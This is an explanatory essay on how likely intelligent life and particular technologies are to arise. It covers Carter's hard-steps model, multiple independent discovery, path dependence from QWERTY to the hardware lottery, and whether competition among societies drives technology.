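Humans are the only known species whose technology has grown over many generations, each improving on the tools of the last. Blount, Lenski and Losos list hominins, the group that includes humans and our extinct close relatives, among evolution's one-offs. They also list octopuses, which are unique as a kind of animal but share their ability to solve problems with other animals. Whether something counts as a one-off therefore depends on whether the description covers the whole animal or a single ability.

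Mills and colleagues doubt that the evolution of human intelligence was as special as it seems. Crows make tools, wolves and monkeys follow another animal's gaze, and many species learn from one another. They cite a review that found no higher human ability that entirely lacked precursors in other animals. They also suggest that humanlike intelligence may have evolved several times among hominins, after which our species drove the others to extinction. An earlier industrial civilisation might have left little that geologists could recognise, though there is no evidence that one existed.

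These points weaken the claim that the last step was improbable, but they don't provide an independent example of it. The ancestor we share with Neanderthals already made stone tools, so Neanderthals are hardly a separate case. Human competition also can't explain why no technological species evolved before us. South America, Australia and Madagascar each spent tens of millions of years in near isolation, with their own mammals and birds, and none produced such a species before people arrived. These few failures don't prove that a technological species is very unlikely, but there is much better evidence that eyes and clever problem-solvers are robust outcomes, because they appeared repeatedly over similar periods.

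### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Humans cannot simply be counted as one success in one attempt, because nobody could have observed a failure. Any planet whose inhabitants ask how likely intelligence is must be one where intelligence evolved. This bias is called an observation selection effect, and it arises because only certain histories contain observers who can study them.

Suppose life begins on a billion planets. If intelligence evolves on one in ten of them, there will be 100 million intelligent species, and if it evolves on one in ten million, there will be about 100. In both cases, every species that wonders about its origins will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. The evolution of intelligence on Earth is therefore little evidence of which case is true. If Earth were the only planet with life, our existence would be much stronger evidence for the higher probability.

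Some philosophers argue instead that our existence does favour the higher probability, because we are more likely to exist at all if there are more observers. Their opponents reply that this rule would make us almost certain of any theory that predicts enough observers, whatever the other evidence.

We could only have observed a history in which every event our existence required took place, including the origin of life and of complex cells, however unlikely those events were. This selection bias applies much less to the intelligence of crows and octopuses, since people could have evolved without them. Their intelligence is therefore better evidence than ours of how readily intelligence evolves, although it covers only the steps after their lineages split from ours.

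### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of human evolution that intelligent life is very rare. Humans appeared when the Earth was almost 5 billion years old, about halfway through the Sun's expected life of 10 billion years. Carter saw no reason why intelligence should take about as long to evolve as a star lasts. If it usually evolved much faster, we should have appeared much earlier. If it usually takes far longer, the few intelligent species that do evolve must appear before their star dies, and many will appear fairly late.

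He explained the long wait by one or more hard steps. These are events that intelligence requires and that, as he puts it in Carter (2007), in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, are against the odds in the time allowed. Suppose life has a window of length *T*, and each hard step has an average waiting time much longer than that. During the window, each step is then about equally likely to happen at any moment once the previous one has happened. On the rare planets where all *n* steps happen in time, their dates are spread like *n* random points on a line of length *T*. The points divide the line into *n* + 1 pieces, including one before the first step and one after the last, and all have the same average length:

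average gap = *T* ÷ (*n* + 1)

With five steps and a window of 5.5 billion years, the average gap is 5.5 ÷ 6, or about 0.9 billion years, regardless of how hard each step is. On the planets where both happened, a step with an average wait of 100 billion years would take as long, on average, as one with an average wait of 10 trillion. The difficulty affects how many planets succeed. If each of the five steps has an average wait of 50 billion years, only about one planet in eight million completes them all.

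The date of the last step depends on the window and the number of steps, as the table shows. Humans appeared after about 4.6 billion years.

| Hard steps | Average date of last step, 10-billion-year window | Average date of last step, 5.5-billion-year window | Average gap, 5.5-billion-year window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 3.7 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 5.0 | 0.5 |

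*Dates and gaps are in billions of years.*

Carter first proposed only one or two steps because he assumed that the Earth would stay habitable as long as the Sun lasted. Later models suggested that the Sun's growing brightness would end most life in roughly one to two billion years, which fits better with more steps. But a single date isn't enough to determine the number of steps. Even with two steps and only one billion years left, there is about a 30% chance that the last step would happen at 4.6 billion years or later.

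Mills and colleagues examine the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells with a nucleus, animals, and humans. The gaps between the earliest firm evidence for each average 0.84 billion years, close to the model's prediction. This match is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, partly because some researchers had already used even spacing to decide which events count as hard steps. The gaps are also more even than the model would usually produce. It predicts equal gaps only on average, and in any one history they should vary by about 0.8 billion years (one standard deviation), but the real ones vary by only 0.2 to 0.4 billion.

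### An environmental explanation

Mills and colleagues propose that there may have been no hard steps, arguing that an event can be unique without being improbable. Evidence of other origins may have disappeared, as Vermeij suggested, or the first species to succeed may have prevented others from succeeding. *Priority effects inhibit the repeated evolution of phototrophy* (2026) applies the second idea to the use of light for energy, which evolved in two very different ways. It argues that organisms using these two methods left too little room for a third, even if a third might otherwise have evolved easily.

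One explanation for why humans appeared so late is that the environment could not support them earlier. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need air with at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen. The atmosphere reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history had passed. Complex cells need much less oxygen, but there was almost none for roughly the first half of that history. On this view, each major step in evolution may have followed fairly predictably once conditions allowed it.

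This answers Carter's claim that nothing could have delayed us, but the rise of oxygen may itself have been unlikely. The oxygen came from photosynthesis, which is a candidate hard step, and its build-up may have depended on unlikely geological events. Mills and colleagues accept that if it did, a version of Carter's model would survive. The coincidence that first interested Carter also needs an explanation, since oxygen could have risen much faster, or too slowly for people ever to evolve. Mills and colleagues suggest that oxygen may rise faster on other planets. They don't claim that they have disproved the hard-steps model or that *Homo sapiens* in particular was inevitable.

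Telescopes that analyse the atmospheres of distant planets may help decide between the two explanations. If oxygen is common on old, Earthlike planets, neither the origin of life nor the rise of oxygen is likely to have been a hard step. If it is rare, at least one of them probably was. Neither finding would show how often animals go on to build technology. To learn that, astronomers would need to find signs of technology elsewhere.

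## Whether technology would turn out the same again

Nobody can rerun the history of technology, but parts of it resemble reruns. Inventors have often worked on the same problem without knowing about each other, and for thousands of years the peoples of the Americas had almost no contact with those of Africa, Asia and Europe. A technology that separate inventors or societies kept producing is a good candidate for one that would appear again if history were rerun.

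### Inventions made more than once

In 1922 the American sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both thought of natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied to patent the telephone on the same day in 1876. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that once a society had railways and electric motors, somebody was bound to build an electric railway. At least six men claimed to have done so. In *Social Change*, a 1924 review of Ogburn's theory, the psychologist Floyd Allport summarised the idea that the existing culture is the "mother of invention" because it supplies the materials and concepts that inventors combine.

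The sociologist Robert Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. He also thought that most discoveries with one known discoverer had potential rivals who gave up when they heard of the discovery. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard, for example, recalled dropping a set of questions after he noticed that several others were pursuing the same line of research.

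Kevin Kelly, a writer who helped to found the magazine Wired, makes a broader case in *Progression of the Inevitable* and in *Convergence*, a chapter of his book *What Technology Wants* (2010). He offers three kinds of evidence:

- Some measures of progress, such as Moore's law, have kept to their course despite attempts to change it.
- Isolated continents developed similar technologies in a similar order.
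- More than one person independently made most inventions and discoveries.

Steady trends are the weakest of the three kinds of evidence. Chip makers kept increasing their research effort to sustain Moore's law, so we can't tell from its steadiness what would have happened if they had stopped. The other two kinds are more useful, and the AI company Mechanize relied on both in a 2025 essay.

Kelly claims only that the general form of an invention is inevitable. At least 23 people made incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison, with different filaments, shapes and voltages, so Kelly concludes that the electric light bulb was bound to appear but that Edison's version was not. The inventor Danny Hillis told him that tens of thousands of people may think of an invention, but fewer than one in ten of them imagine how to make it. Only one in ten of those work out the details, and one in ten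 of those get a design to work for long. Usually, Hillis said, only one person makes it catch on.

### The chance that nobody finds it

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared discoveries to 1,000 apples on a tree. If 1,000 blindfolded people each reach up and grab an apple at random, some grab the same one and some apples stay on the tree. When many people each have a small chance of making a particular discovery, the number who make it follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution:

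chance of exactly *k* finders = *μᵏ* × *e*⁻*ᵘ* ÷ *k*!, with *u* = *μ*

Here *μ* is the average number of finders per discovery, *e* is about 2.718, and *k*! means *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1. If *μ* is 1, the chance that nobody makes the discovery is *e*⁻¹, or 37%. The table compares this model with the 264 multiple discoveries that Merton collected.

| Finders | Expected among 1,000 possible discoveries | Merton's cases |
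|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 368 | not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 1 | 11 |

The psychologist Dean Simonton later fitted the same kind of model to more than 1,400 cases. Kelly takes the fit as a sign that discovery is a lottery in which individual inventors are replaceable. That is a fair reading of discovery in general, but in the same model more than a third of possible discoveries are never made, and 58% of those that are made have only one finder.

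The 37% chance that nobody makes the discovery applies to one period, during which it is within reach and one person makes it on average. If people keep trying just as hard, the chance that it stays unmade falls to 14% after two such periods and below 1% after five. The model therefore supports the claim that the discovery is very likely in the long run, provided that the search continues.

The fit is also worse than it looks. In a Poisson distribution, the ratio of triple to double discoveries should be *μ* ÷ 3, and the ratio of quadruple to triple discoveries should be *μ* ÷ 4. Merton's figures give a *μ* of 0.85 from the first ratio and 1.33 from the second, so no single average fits both. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) found that four collections of multiples, including Merton's and Simonton's, all had more discoveries with many finders than the Poisson model predicts.

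One likely reason is that some ideas attract far more people than others. Suppose half of all possible discoveries have an average of 1.9 finders and the other half an average of 0.1. The overall average is still 1, but people miss 15% of the popular half and 90% of the neglected half. Almost all the multiples come from the popular half, so a historian who studied only multiples would hardly notice the neglected discoveries.

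### How common multiples really are

Lists of multiples can't show how common they are, because the lists don't draw on a complete record of discoveries. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews attempts to measure how often multiples occur. The best data come from structural biology, where researchers usually deposit a protein's structure in a shared database before publishing it. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used these confidential deposits to identify separate teams working on the same protein. They found multiple independent discovery for 2.9% of proteins. If one average applied to every protein, the Poisson model would produce that figure with a *μ* of only 0.06, and 94% of possible discoveries would go unmade in each period.

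A scientist's risk of being beaten to a result can be low on any one project but high over a career. In a 1966 survey by the sociologist Warren Hagstrom, 63% of scientists said that somebody else had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2% said that it had already happened on their current project. If they were halfway through those projects on average, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5%. At that risk, a scientist who completes 40 projects has a 64% chance of being beaten at least once.

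Clancy uses these rates to estimate how long a discovery might have been delayed if its discoverer had dropped it. If somebody else has a 2% to 3% chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54% to 67% chance that nobody will within 20 years. He thinks most papers and patents have little redundancy. The figure from patent disputes is even lower, with only about 0.02% of successful US applications leading to a formal decision about who invented something first.

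Important ideas appear less likely to go undiscovered. Hill and Stein found that many more teams worked on proteins with features that predict many citations. If the yearly chance of rediscovery is 10%, the chance that an idea is still missing after 20 years falls to 12%. Clancy concludes that the main lines of development in science and technology are fairly robust, but the smaller developments that branch off them are not. He thinks discoveries are most fragile when nobody can foresee their importance. Gregor Mendel's work on heredity may be an example. He published it in the 1860s, but biologists mostly ignored it until three of them reached similar results around 1900.

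These estimates assume the yearly chance stays constant. It could rise as researchers fill in the surrounding knowledge, or fall as they move on to other subjects. The estimates also leave out people who, like Hadamard, abandoned a project before they had anything to submit.

### Shared clues and loose matches

Two discoveries of the same thing may be less independent than they appear. Darwin and Wallace both drew on Thomas Malthus's essay on population. During the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each worked out the four-factor formula, which describes whether a nuclear chain reaction can sustain itself. Secrecy kept the teams apart, and Kelly considers their agreement strong evidence that the formula was inevitable. But they all started from the discovery of nuclear fission, which German chemists published in early 1939. The teams' agreement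 shows that physicists who knew about fission were likely to find the formula, but it is much weaker evidence that fission itself would have been discovered at about that time.

Long separations between researchers give a better test. During the First World War, scientists on each side had trouble getting the other side's journals. According to a study that Clancy describes, the titles of their papers became less alike with each year of the worst disruption. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole areas that American mathematicians had barely explored. The mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years before a Soviet colleague told him how much work had already been done on others like it. Still, Clancy notes that the end of this isolation had no obvious dramatic effect on the quality of mathematics. Perhaps the most important ideas had already crossed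 the border, or both sides had found them independently.

The number of multiples also depends on what counts as the same discovery. The astronomers John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier both predicted where to find Neptune in 1846, but they calculated different orbits. Only two of the six wartime teams used the four-factor formula in their experiments, and one of those built the bomb. A broad description such as "electric light" will match more inventions than a narrow one such as "a lamp with a carbonised bamboo filament". Kelly accepts this, but it means a longer list of multiples may partly reflect looser descriptions.

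Li and colleagues tried to replace such judgements with a measurement. They used citations to find papers that had displaced an earlier paper on the same problem, and treated papers that displaced the same earlier paper as multiple discoveries. They found that these discoveries were not statistically independent, but they still call breakthroughs inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. One of their cases is the double helix of DNA, which James Watson and Francis Crick proposed in 1953 and Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling supported in the same issue of *Nature*. It is a poor example of separate discovery, because Watson and Crick had used Franklin's results.

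Their measure, the disruption index, is also disputed. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) argues that the index's meaning is too vague to support conclusions about innovation. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) shows that the index can miss simultaneous discoveries when one paper cites the other. Any study that starts from successful papers also leaves out possible breakthroughs that nobody made.

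### What isolated societies had in common

People reached the Americas during the last ice age and then had almost no contact with the other inhabited continents until 1492, apart from some across the Bering Strait and a brief Norse settlement. They brought fire, stone tools and sewing with them, but they invented agriculture independently. Kelly counts six separate origins of farming, and people domesticated wheat, rice and maize in different places.

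All these origins came after the ice age, although modern humans had already existed for well over 100,000 years. Some researchers think the earlier climate was too cold, dry and changeable for farming. If so, farming was unlikely to arise before the climate improved and very likely to arise afterwards.

States and writing also appeared on both sides of the Atlantic. Peoples in Mesoamerica, which covers much of Mexico and northern Central America, built cities and invented writing without learning either from Eurasia. No society in South America is known to have invented graphic writing, according to the anthropology magazine Sapiens, but the Inca ruled a large empire there using khipus, sets of knotted cords. Archaeology's *A Knotty Problem* (2025) reports that khipus recorded dates, inventories and taxes. So large states may reliably develop ways of keeping records, though not always with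 marks on a surface.

The wheel is a harder case. In a passage reproduced in Zero Waste Institute's *1491, The Book, by Charles Mann*, Mann describes small figurines that archaeologists found buried with clay discs at Tres Zapotes in Mexico. The discs served as wheels for some of the animal figurines, but there is no evidence that Mesoamericans used wheels for transport. They had no large domesticated animals to pull carts, and steep or wet ground would have made carts less useful. That can't be the whole explanation, because handcarts and potter's wheels need no animals.

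On his website The Technium, Kelly distinguishes inventions that someone builds at least once from inventions that people widely adopt. He considers it trivial to call the first kind inevitable, since somebody will eventually build almost anything that can be built. Mesoamericans built wheeled toys, but the toys did not change how they moved goods.

Kelly also compared the order in which 53 prehistoric innovations appeared separately in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in East Asia and Australia, using a list by the archaeologist John Troeng. The order was very similar in the three regions, with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean identical. Adding the Americas reduced it to 0.85. Part of the similarity arises because some inventions require others, as cloth requires thread. The list includes only innovations that appeared in all three regions, so the correlation doesn't measure how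 many others appeared in just one. As far as archaeologists can tell, people in the Americas invented only 22 of the 53.

### Lost tools in Tasmania

Societies can also lose technology. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia about 12,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found bone tools in older Tasmanian sites but not in those from roughly the last 3,000 years. By the time Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had far fewer kinds of tools than mainland peoples.

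In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that the population had become too small to maintain difficult skills. In his model, everybody tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse, but a few happen to do better. A large population usually includes somebody who does better, so the best level of skill rises, but a small one may have nobody who even matches the previous expert, so the best level falls.

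Others dispute that this happened. Dwight Read argued that the Tasmanians' tools suited the way they lived, and other critics suggest that they gave up fishing because seals and shellfish were better sources of food. In Oceania, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found that larger island populations had more kinds of fishing tools, but studies of hunter-gatherers in other regions have not found a clear effect of population size. If Henrich is right, steady accumulation requires a large enough network of people as well as good ideas.

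### Whether premodern cases count

In a 2026 series of essays, Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, collects cases in which societies took surprisingly different technological paths. They include Cahokia, a large, hierarchical society in what is now Illinois that had no writing, and the charts that Pacific navigators made from sticks. People who consider technology inevitable often reply that such cases are frivolous, dead ends, or simply the result of local materials and needs, objections that Maas answers elsewhere in the series.

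*No True Scotland* addresses the reply that these were not real technological civilisations. The title refers to the fallacy of defending a generalisation by redefining its terms to exclude each counterexample. If "civilisation" means a society with writing, wheels and stone monuments, all civilisations have converged on those features by definition.

Maas considers five possible tests of a technological civilisation and rejects them all:

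- Familiar features such as monuments and roads make the argument circular, and societies without an obvious hierarchy also built huge structures.
- Lasting art favours societies that built in stone. The Kushan Empire, in what is now Pakistan, built an enormous wooden tower that eventually burned down after lightning strikes.
- Human welfare would exclude many inventive societies that were oppressive.
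- Survival is a poor guide, because simpler societies sometimes defeated or outlasted more complex ones.
- A contribution to the Industrial Revolution would be a more relevant test, but historians disagree about what caused it.

The last problem has practical consequences. If the decisive factor was cheap coal, few earlier choices outside mining mattered. If it was the spread of ideas, printing mattered more. If it was a culture of improvement, people's attitudes may have mattered more than the particular technologies.

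Maas therefore proposes to include cases of both convergence and divergence and to weigh each individually. He accepts that we can learn more from recent societies that resemble ours. This is a good argument against ignoring Cahokia, but it doesn't settle how much weight Cahokia should get. Neither a collection of surprising differences nor a list of surprising coincidences is a representative sample. The cases of divergence do show that people can run a complex society without some technologies that seem essential. But conquest and disease ended many of these societies early, so we can't tell from these cases whether they would have adopted the technologies later.

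### How early luck can become permanent

Path dependence means that early choices or accidents have a lasting effect on which option prevails. A simple model starts with one red ball and one blue ball in an urn. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times.

If the first ball drawn is red, the share of red rises from 50% to 67%. If the urn already holds 500 balls of each colour, drawing a red one raises the share only to 50.05%. The share therefore moves around at first and then settles. Before the first draw, it is equally likely to settle at any value between 0% and 100%. Once the first ball drawn is red, red has a 75% chance of ending up in the majority. Red is no better than the other colour, though someone who saw only the settled urn might look for a reason why it was.

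The economist Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how buyers' choices can have a similar effect. Suppose that half of all buyers get a benefit of 10 from technology A and 6 from technology B, and the other half get the reverse. Each earlier buyer of a technology adds 1 to its benefit, because more users mean more spare parts, training and improvements. The two types of buyer arrive in random order, and each chooses the technology that offers them the greater benefit at the time.

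At first people choose according to taste, so A's lead over B moves up and down at random, like the coin-tossing walkers described earlier. Once one technology is five buyers ahead, its extra benefit outweighs any preference for its rival, so everybody chooses it from then on. It takes 25 buyers on average for a lead that large to appear. One of the technologies will almost certainly win in this way, and it could be either.

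The technology that wins can also be the worse one. In another of Arthur's examples, technology A starts with a benefit of 10 that rises by 1 for every ten users, while technology B starts at 4 and rises by 3. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the next. After 100 adoptions, A provides a benefit of 20, but B would have provided 34.

These results depend on a technology's benefits growing as more people use it. If the benefits stay constant, the market reflects what people prefer. A government or large company could also move the market away from an inferior technology by paying early users to switch, and a new technology may be so much better that the old one's lead no longer matters.

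### Keyboards, reactors and bicycles

The economic historian Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example of path dependence in 1985. Typewriter makers adopted the layout in the 1870s, typists learned it, and employers then bought machines that typists could use. David argued that this locked in a worse layout than the one August Dvorak patented in 1936. He cited US Navy experiments in which faster typing on Dvorak's layout soon repaid the cost of retraining.

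Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found serious flaws in the Navy study and noted that Dvorak himself may have been involved in it. In a better-controlled government test in 1956, experienced typists gained more from extra practice on QWERTY than retrained typists gained on Dvorak. Liebowitz and Margolis concluded that QWERTY was about as good as the alternatives, so there was no costly mistake to correct.

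They may well be right about the cost, but that doesn't make QWERTY inevitable. If several layouts are about equally good, we can't expect QWERTY to win again because of its quality. A rerun of history would probably still produce keyboards with a key for each letter, at least for languages with small alphabets, but the keys could easily be in a different order.

Most of the world's nuclear power reactors use ordinary water to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons. In 1990 the economist Robin Cowan traced the dominance of these light-water reactors to the US Navy, which chose them for submarines in the early 1950s. That gave American manufacturers experience with the design just as the government wanted a civilian reactor quickly. Subsidies then helped the manufacturers sell it in Europe. Cowan argued that gas-cooled or heavy-water reactors might have been better for producing electricity,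 though nobody can be sure, because they never received as much development. Light-water reactors did not displace every alternative, since Canada continued to build heavy-water reactors and Britain gas-cooled ones.

Technologies that were abandoned are generally hard to judge. The historian Thomas Misa, quoted in The Convivial Society's *Resistance Is Futile*, writes that people see only the results and wrongly assume there was no other path. Abandoned designs were never fully developed, so they often look worse than they might have become.

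In 1984, the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the history of the bicycle to show that people may also disagree about what a technology is for. Young athletic men liked the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s because riding it was fast and daring. Many women and older riders considered it dangerous. Pinch and Bijker treated it almost as two machines, a success for the young men and a failure for the others.

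The air-filled tyre had a similar history. John Dunlop introduced it in 1888 to reduce vibration. Sporting cyclists had no interest in comfort and made fun of its looks, but they accepted it as a way to go faster once riders with air tyres began to win races. By the late 1890s most makers had settled on the low bicycle with two equal wheels, a chain and air tyres.

Pinch and Bijker show that engineering alone did not determine which bicycle design won, because people had to decide what made one design better than another. But physics limited which designs could satisfy both the riders who wanted safety and those who wanted speed. The low bicycle was safer, and with air tyres it was also faster. Its basic form has lasted for more than a century, so it may be a fairly robust outcome.

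The date of an invention seems much less inevitable than the invention itself. *Epistemic standards for “Why did it take so long to invent X?”*, a post on the blog The Roots of Progress, lists the bicycle and the cotton gin among inventions that seem to have arrived long after they became possible. Other inventions appear long before they become common. According to Asterisk's *the universal tech tree*, gunsmiths were making revolvers in the 1500s, about three centuries before the guns were widely used.

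### The hardware lottery

In a 2020 essay, *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker described path dependence in AI. She argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals.

Her main example is the neural network. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had most of the main ideas behind the image-recognition networks that became famous in 2012, including an efficient way to calculate how each parameter should change. But networks need huge numbers of simple calculations that can run in parallel, and the ordinary processors of the time mostly worked one step at a time, which was better suited to programs that followed explicit rules. Neural networks became practical on a large scale only after researchers learned to train them on graphics processors.

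Maas points out that this was not really a permanent lock-in, since neural networks recovered. The lottery delayed their success and gave rule-based programs an advantage in the meantime. It may have had a more lasting effect on other approaches. Hooker warned that as manufacturers design more chips specifically for neural networks, ideas that need different hardware become more expensive to test. Nobody knows whether any of those ideas would have worked better, so the success of neural networks is not evidence that capable AI required them.

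### Broad paradigms and the Industrial Revolution

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy combines much of this evidence. He thinks path dependence is probably strong, because there are far more possible technologies than people can try, and an early lead tends to grow. Policy and accidents can therefore greatly affect the timing, order and details of inventions.

Clancy also gives reasons why technology might turn out similarly. Only a small part of the space of possible technologies may be useful, and researchers can discover the same regularities of nature by many routes. People can also survey the possibilities ahead much better than biological evolution can. He therefore suspects that the major technological paradigms would eventually appear in some form in most histories in which technology kept improving, though he doesn't assume that it would keep improving.

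A stronger claim comes from models in which inventors combine existing ideas. Clancy works through one in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*. Suppose a society has 100 ideas and tests every pair, and 1% of the pairs produce a useful new idea. The 4,950 pairs yield 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form 6,076 untested pairs, which yield another 61, for a total of 210. Growth looks slow for several rounds and then speeds up sharply, as the total rises to 319, then to about 600, 1,900 and 19,000.

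In *Explaining Technology* (2023), Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues developed a more elaborate version and tested it on 2,000 years of estimates of world economic output and on US patents from 1835 to 2010. The model reproduces a long period of little change followed by a sudden acceleration about 250 years ago. They conclude that the Industrial Revolution was inevitable once this process had begun, at least two thousand years ago. Clancy explains that an earlier version of the argument implied that an industrial revolution was inevitable somewhere at some time, but was not meant to explain why it began in Britain.

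That conclusion depends on the model's assumptions. In Clancy's example, a society with only ten ideas has 45 pairs to test. There is a 64% chance that none of them works, which would leave the society with nothing new to combine and end its progress. The example also assumes that people never forget an idea, which may not have been true in Tasmania, and that the share of useful combinations stays the same. Clancy describes work by the economist Martin Weitzman in which growth can stop if ideas become harder to combine. An explosion can also slow down for lack of money or researchers, because the number of combinations soon exceeds what anybody could test.

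A good match with past economic growth cannot rule out other explanations either, since only one world economy has gone through an industrial revolution. The model also predicts how many useful things people will make, but not which ones. Two societies could both follow its curve, one with steam engines and railways and the other with very different machines.

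## Competition as a cause of technological direction, and cases of restraint

Competition might push a society toward particular technologies, which invention alone need not do. If countries and companies that adopt a technology regularly outcompete those that refuse it, the technology will spread even where most people dislike it. Vinge relied on this argument when he claimed that a ban on superhuman AI would fail.

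### Technological determinism

Karl Marx wrote in 1847 that the hand mill produces a society with feudal lords and the steam mill produces one with industrial capitalists. Scholars disagree about how literally he meant this, because he also gave property and class conflict a large role in history.

The American economist Robert Heilbroner defended a limited version of technological determinism in a 1967 essay, *Do Machines Make History?* He argued that technologies appear in a fairly fixed order. For example, engineers couldn't build good steam engines until metalworkers could make accurate cylinders. But he thought machines shaped society strongly only in certain periods, above all under modern capitalism, when technical change had sped up and governments had hardly begun to control it.

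In *The Technological Society* (1954), the French sociologist Jacques Ellul described a world in which people adopt whatever method is most efficient and stop asking what it is for. According to UMSL's *Technological Determinism*, a set of university lecture notes, he blamed people for giving up their responsibility and did not think the process was strictly unstoppable. The American political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) that people may control each new development while nobody controls the overall course. He called this technological drift, in which unintended effects accumulate and people adapt to them.

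By the 1980s many historians and sociologists were using "technological determinism" as a criticism. Pinch and Bijker's history of the bicycle, for example, showed how much a story about machines alone leaves out. Critics also made the political complaint that people in power can present their own decisions as technical necessities. In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble described two ways of automating machine tools after the Second World War. Engineers could record a skilled worker's movements and play them back, or program the movements mathematically. Noble argued that programming prevailed partly because managers wanted control of the workshop. There was also a technical reason, since the US Air Force, which paid for much of the work, needed aircraft parts that were very hard to cut by hand.

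### Selection among societies

The political scientist Allan Dafoe defended a version of the idea in *On Technological Determinism*, a 2015 article in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*. He complained that scholars mostly used the term to dismiss others' claims. He redefined it as a family of views that put more emphasis on technology's tendency to develop by itself and to shape society. Someone can hold such a view without denying that people make choices.

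Dafoe argues that historians who study technology at different scales can reach different conclusions and both be right about what they study. A historian who follows one invention for ten years will find people arguing, changing their minds and choosing between designs. One who compares whole societies over five centuries may find that nearly all of them ended up with guns, railways and factories.

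To explain the large-scale pattern, he proposed a theory called military–economic adaptationism, in which economic and military competition keeps societies on a narrow range of paths. This kind of selection requires three conditions:

1. Societies differ in their technologies and in how they organise themselves.
2. Some of these differences help them to grow richer or win wars, and their rivals are strong enough for this to matter.
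3. The successful arrangements last and spread, whether through growth, conquest or imitation.

Suppose there are ten countries with equal economies. One adopts a technology that makes its economy grow by 5% a year, while the others refuse it and grow by 2%. Even if no country ever changes its mind, the adopter's share of total output rises from 10% to 32% after 50 years and 67% after 100. It produces half of all output after about 76 years. If there are 100 countries and only one adopts the technology, this takes about 159 years, so a larger share of countries refusing delays the result but doesn't prevent it. Competition can't favor the technology if every country refuses it. The result would also change if the others could force the adopter to stop, or if its advantage wore off.

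If the theory is right, technology should move over long periods towards whatever brings wealth and military power, which may not be what most people want. Institutions should change along with it, because a modern army needs taxes, schools and factories. Where competition is weak, people should have more freedom to choose.

Japan's history fits all three. Portuguese traders brought guns in 1543, and within decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. After the Tokugawa shoguns united the country in the early 1600s, they restricted gunmaking and foreign contact. Licensed gunsmiths kept working and farmers used guns against wild animals, so this was not the 250-year ban on firearms that people sometimes call it. But with no major wars to fight, the government could safely let its weapons fall behind.

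In 1853 an American squadron that included steam warships arrived and demanded that Japan open its ports. In the Meiji Restoration of 1868, reformers overthrew the shogunate in the emperor's name. They ended the privileges of the samurai, introduced conscription, and built railways and shipyards. By 1905 Japan had defeated Russia. The reformers could choose, for example, whether to model their army on France's or Germany's, but refusing industrial weapons would have left Japan unable to defend itself against countries that had them. China adapted more slowly and lost several wars, though it survived and industrialised later. Selection can therefore work through imitation, even when the states that fall behind survive.

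### Evidence that rivalry matters

In *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (2013), Peter Turchin and colleagues simulated the growth of states in Africa, Europe and Asia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. In their model, the spread of chariots and cavalry made war more intense, which favoured the burdensome institutions that hold large societies together. The model accounted for 65% of the variation in where and when large states appeared, compared with 16% for a version without the spread of military technology. However, other things that travelled along the same routes, such as trade, might produce a similar map.

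A later study by Turchin's group, *Rise of the War Machines* (2021), examined what drove military technology itself. The technology advanced with world population, the connections between regions, and key inventions such as ironworking and horse riding. The size and government of individual states made little difference. This agrees with Dafoe's view that the pattern is clearest on a large scale.

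In *Technological Change and the International System*, Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad (2021) examined two centuries of data and found that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among rival states than when a few states held most of it. Governments also promoted adoption more when they worried about foreign competition. Because most countries were adopting technologies invented elsewhere, the study is good evidence that rivalry speeds up the spread of technology, but not that it determines what people invent.

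### The completion conjecture

Even without rivalry, people might eventually invent nearly everything useful. The technological completion conjecture, which Bostrom (2009) proposed in *The Future of Humanity*, holds that unless science and technology effectively stop, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that any possible technology could provide, though the order and timing may vary. As general knowledge and tools improve, even a neglected capability should become obtainable with very little effort, or people may reach it by another route.

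In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg gives the example of the mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage planned in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991, long after electronic computers had provided the same capability. Sandberg also points out that the conjecture can't apply to every possible machine, because the number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts and people will never build most of them. He considers this objection uninteresting, because what matters is whether people can get the significant capabilities.

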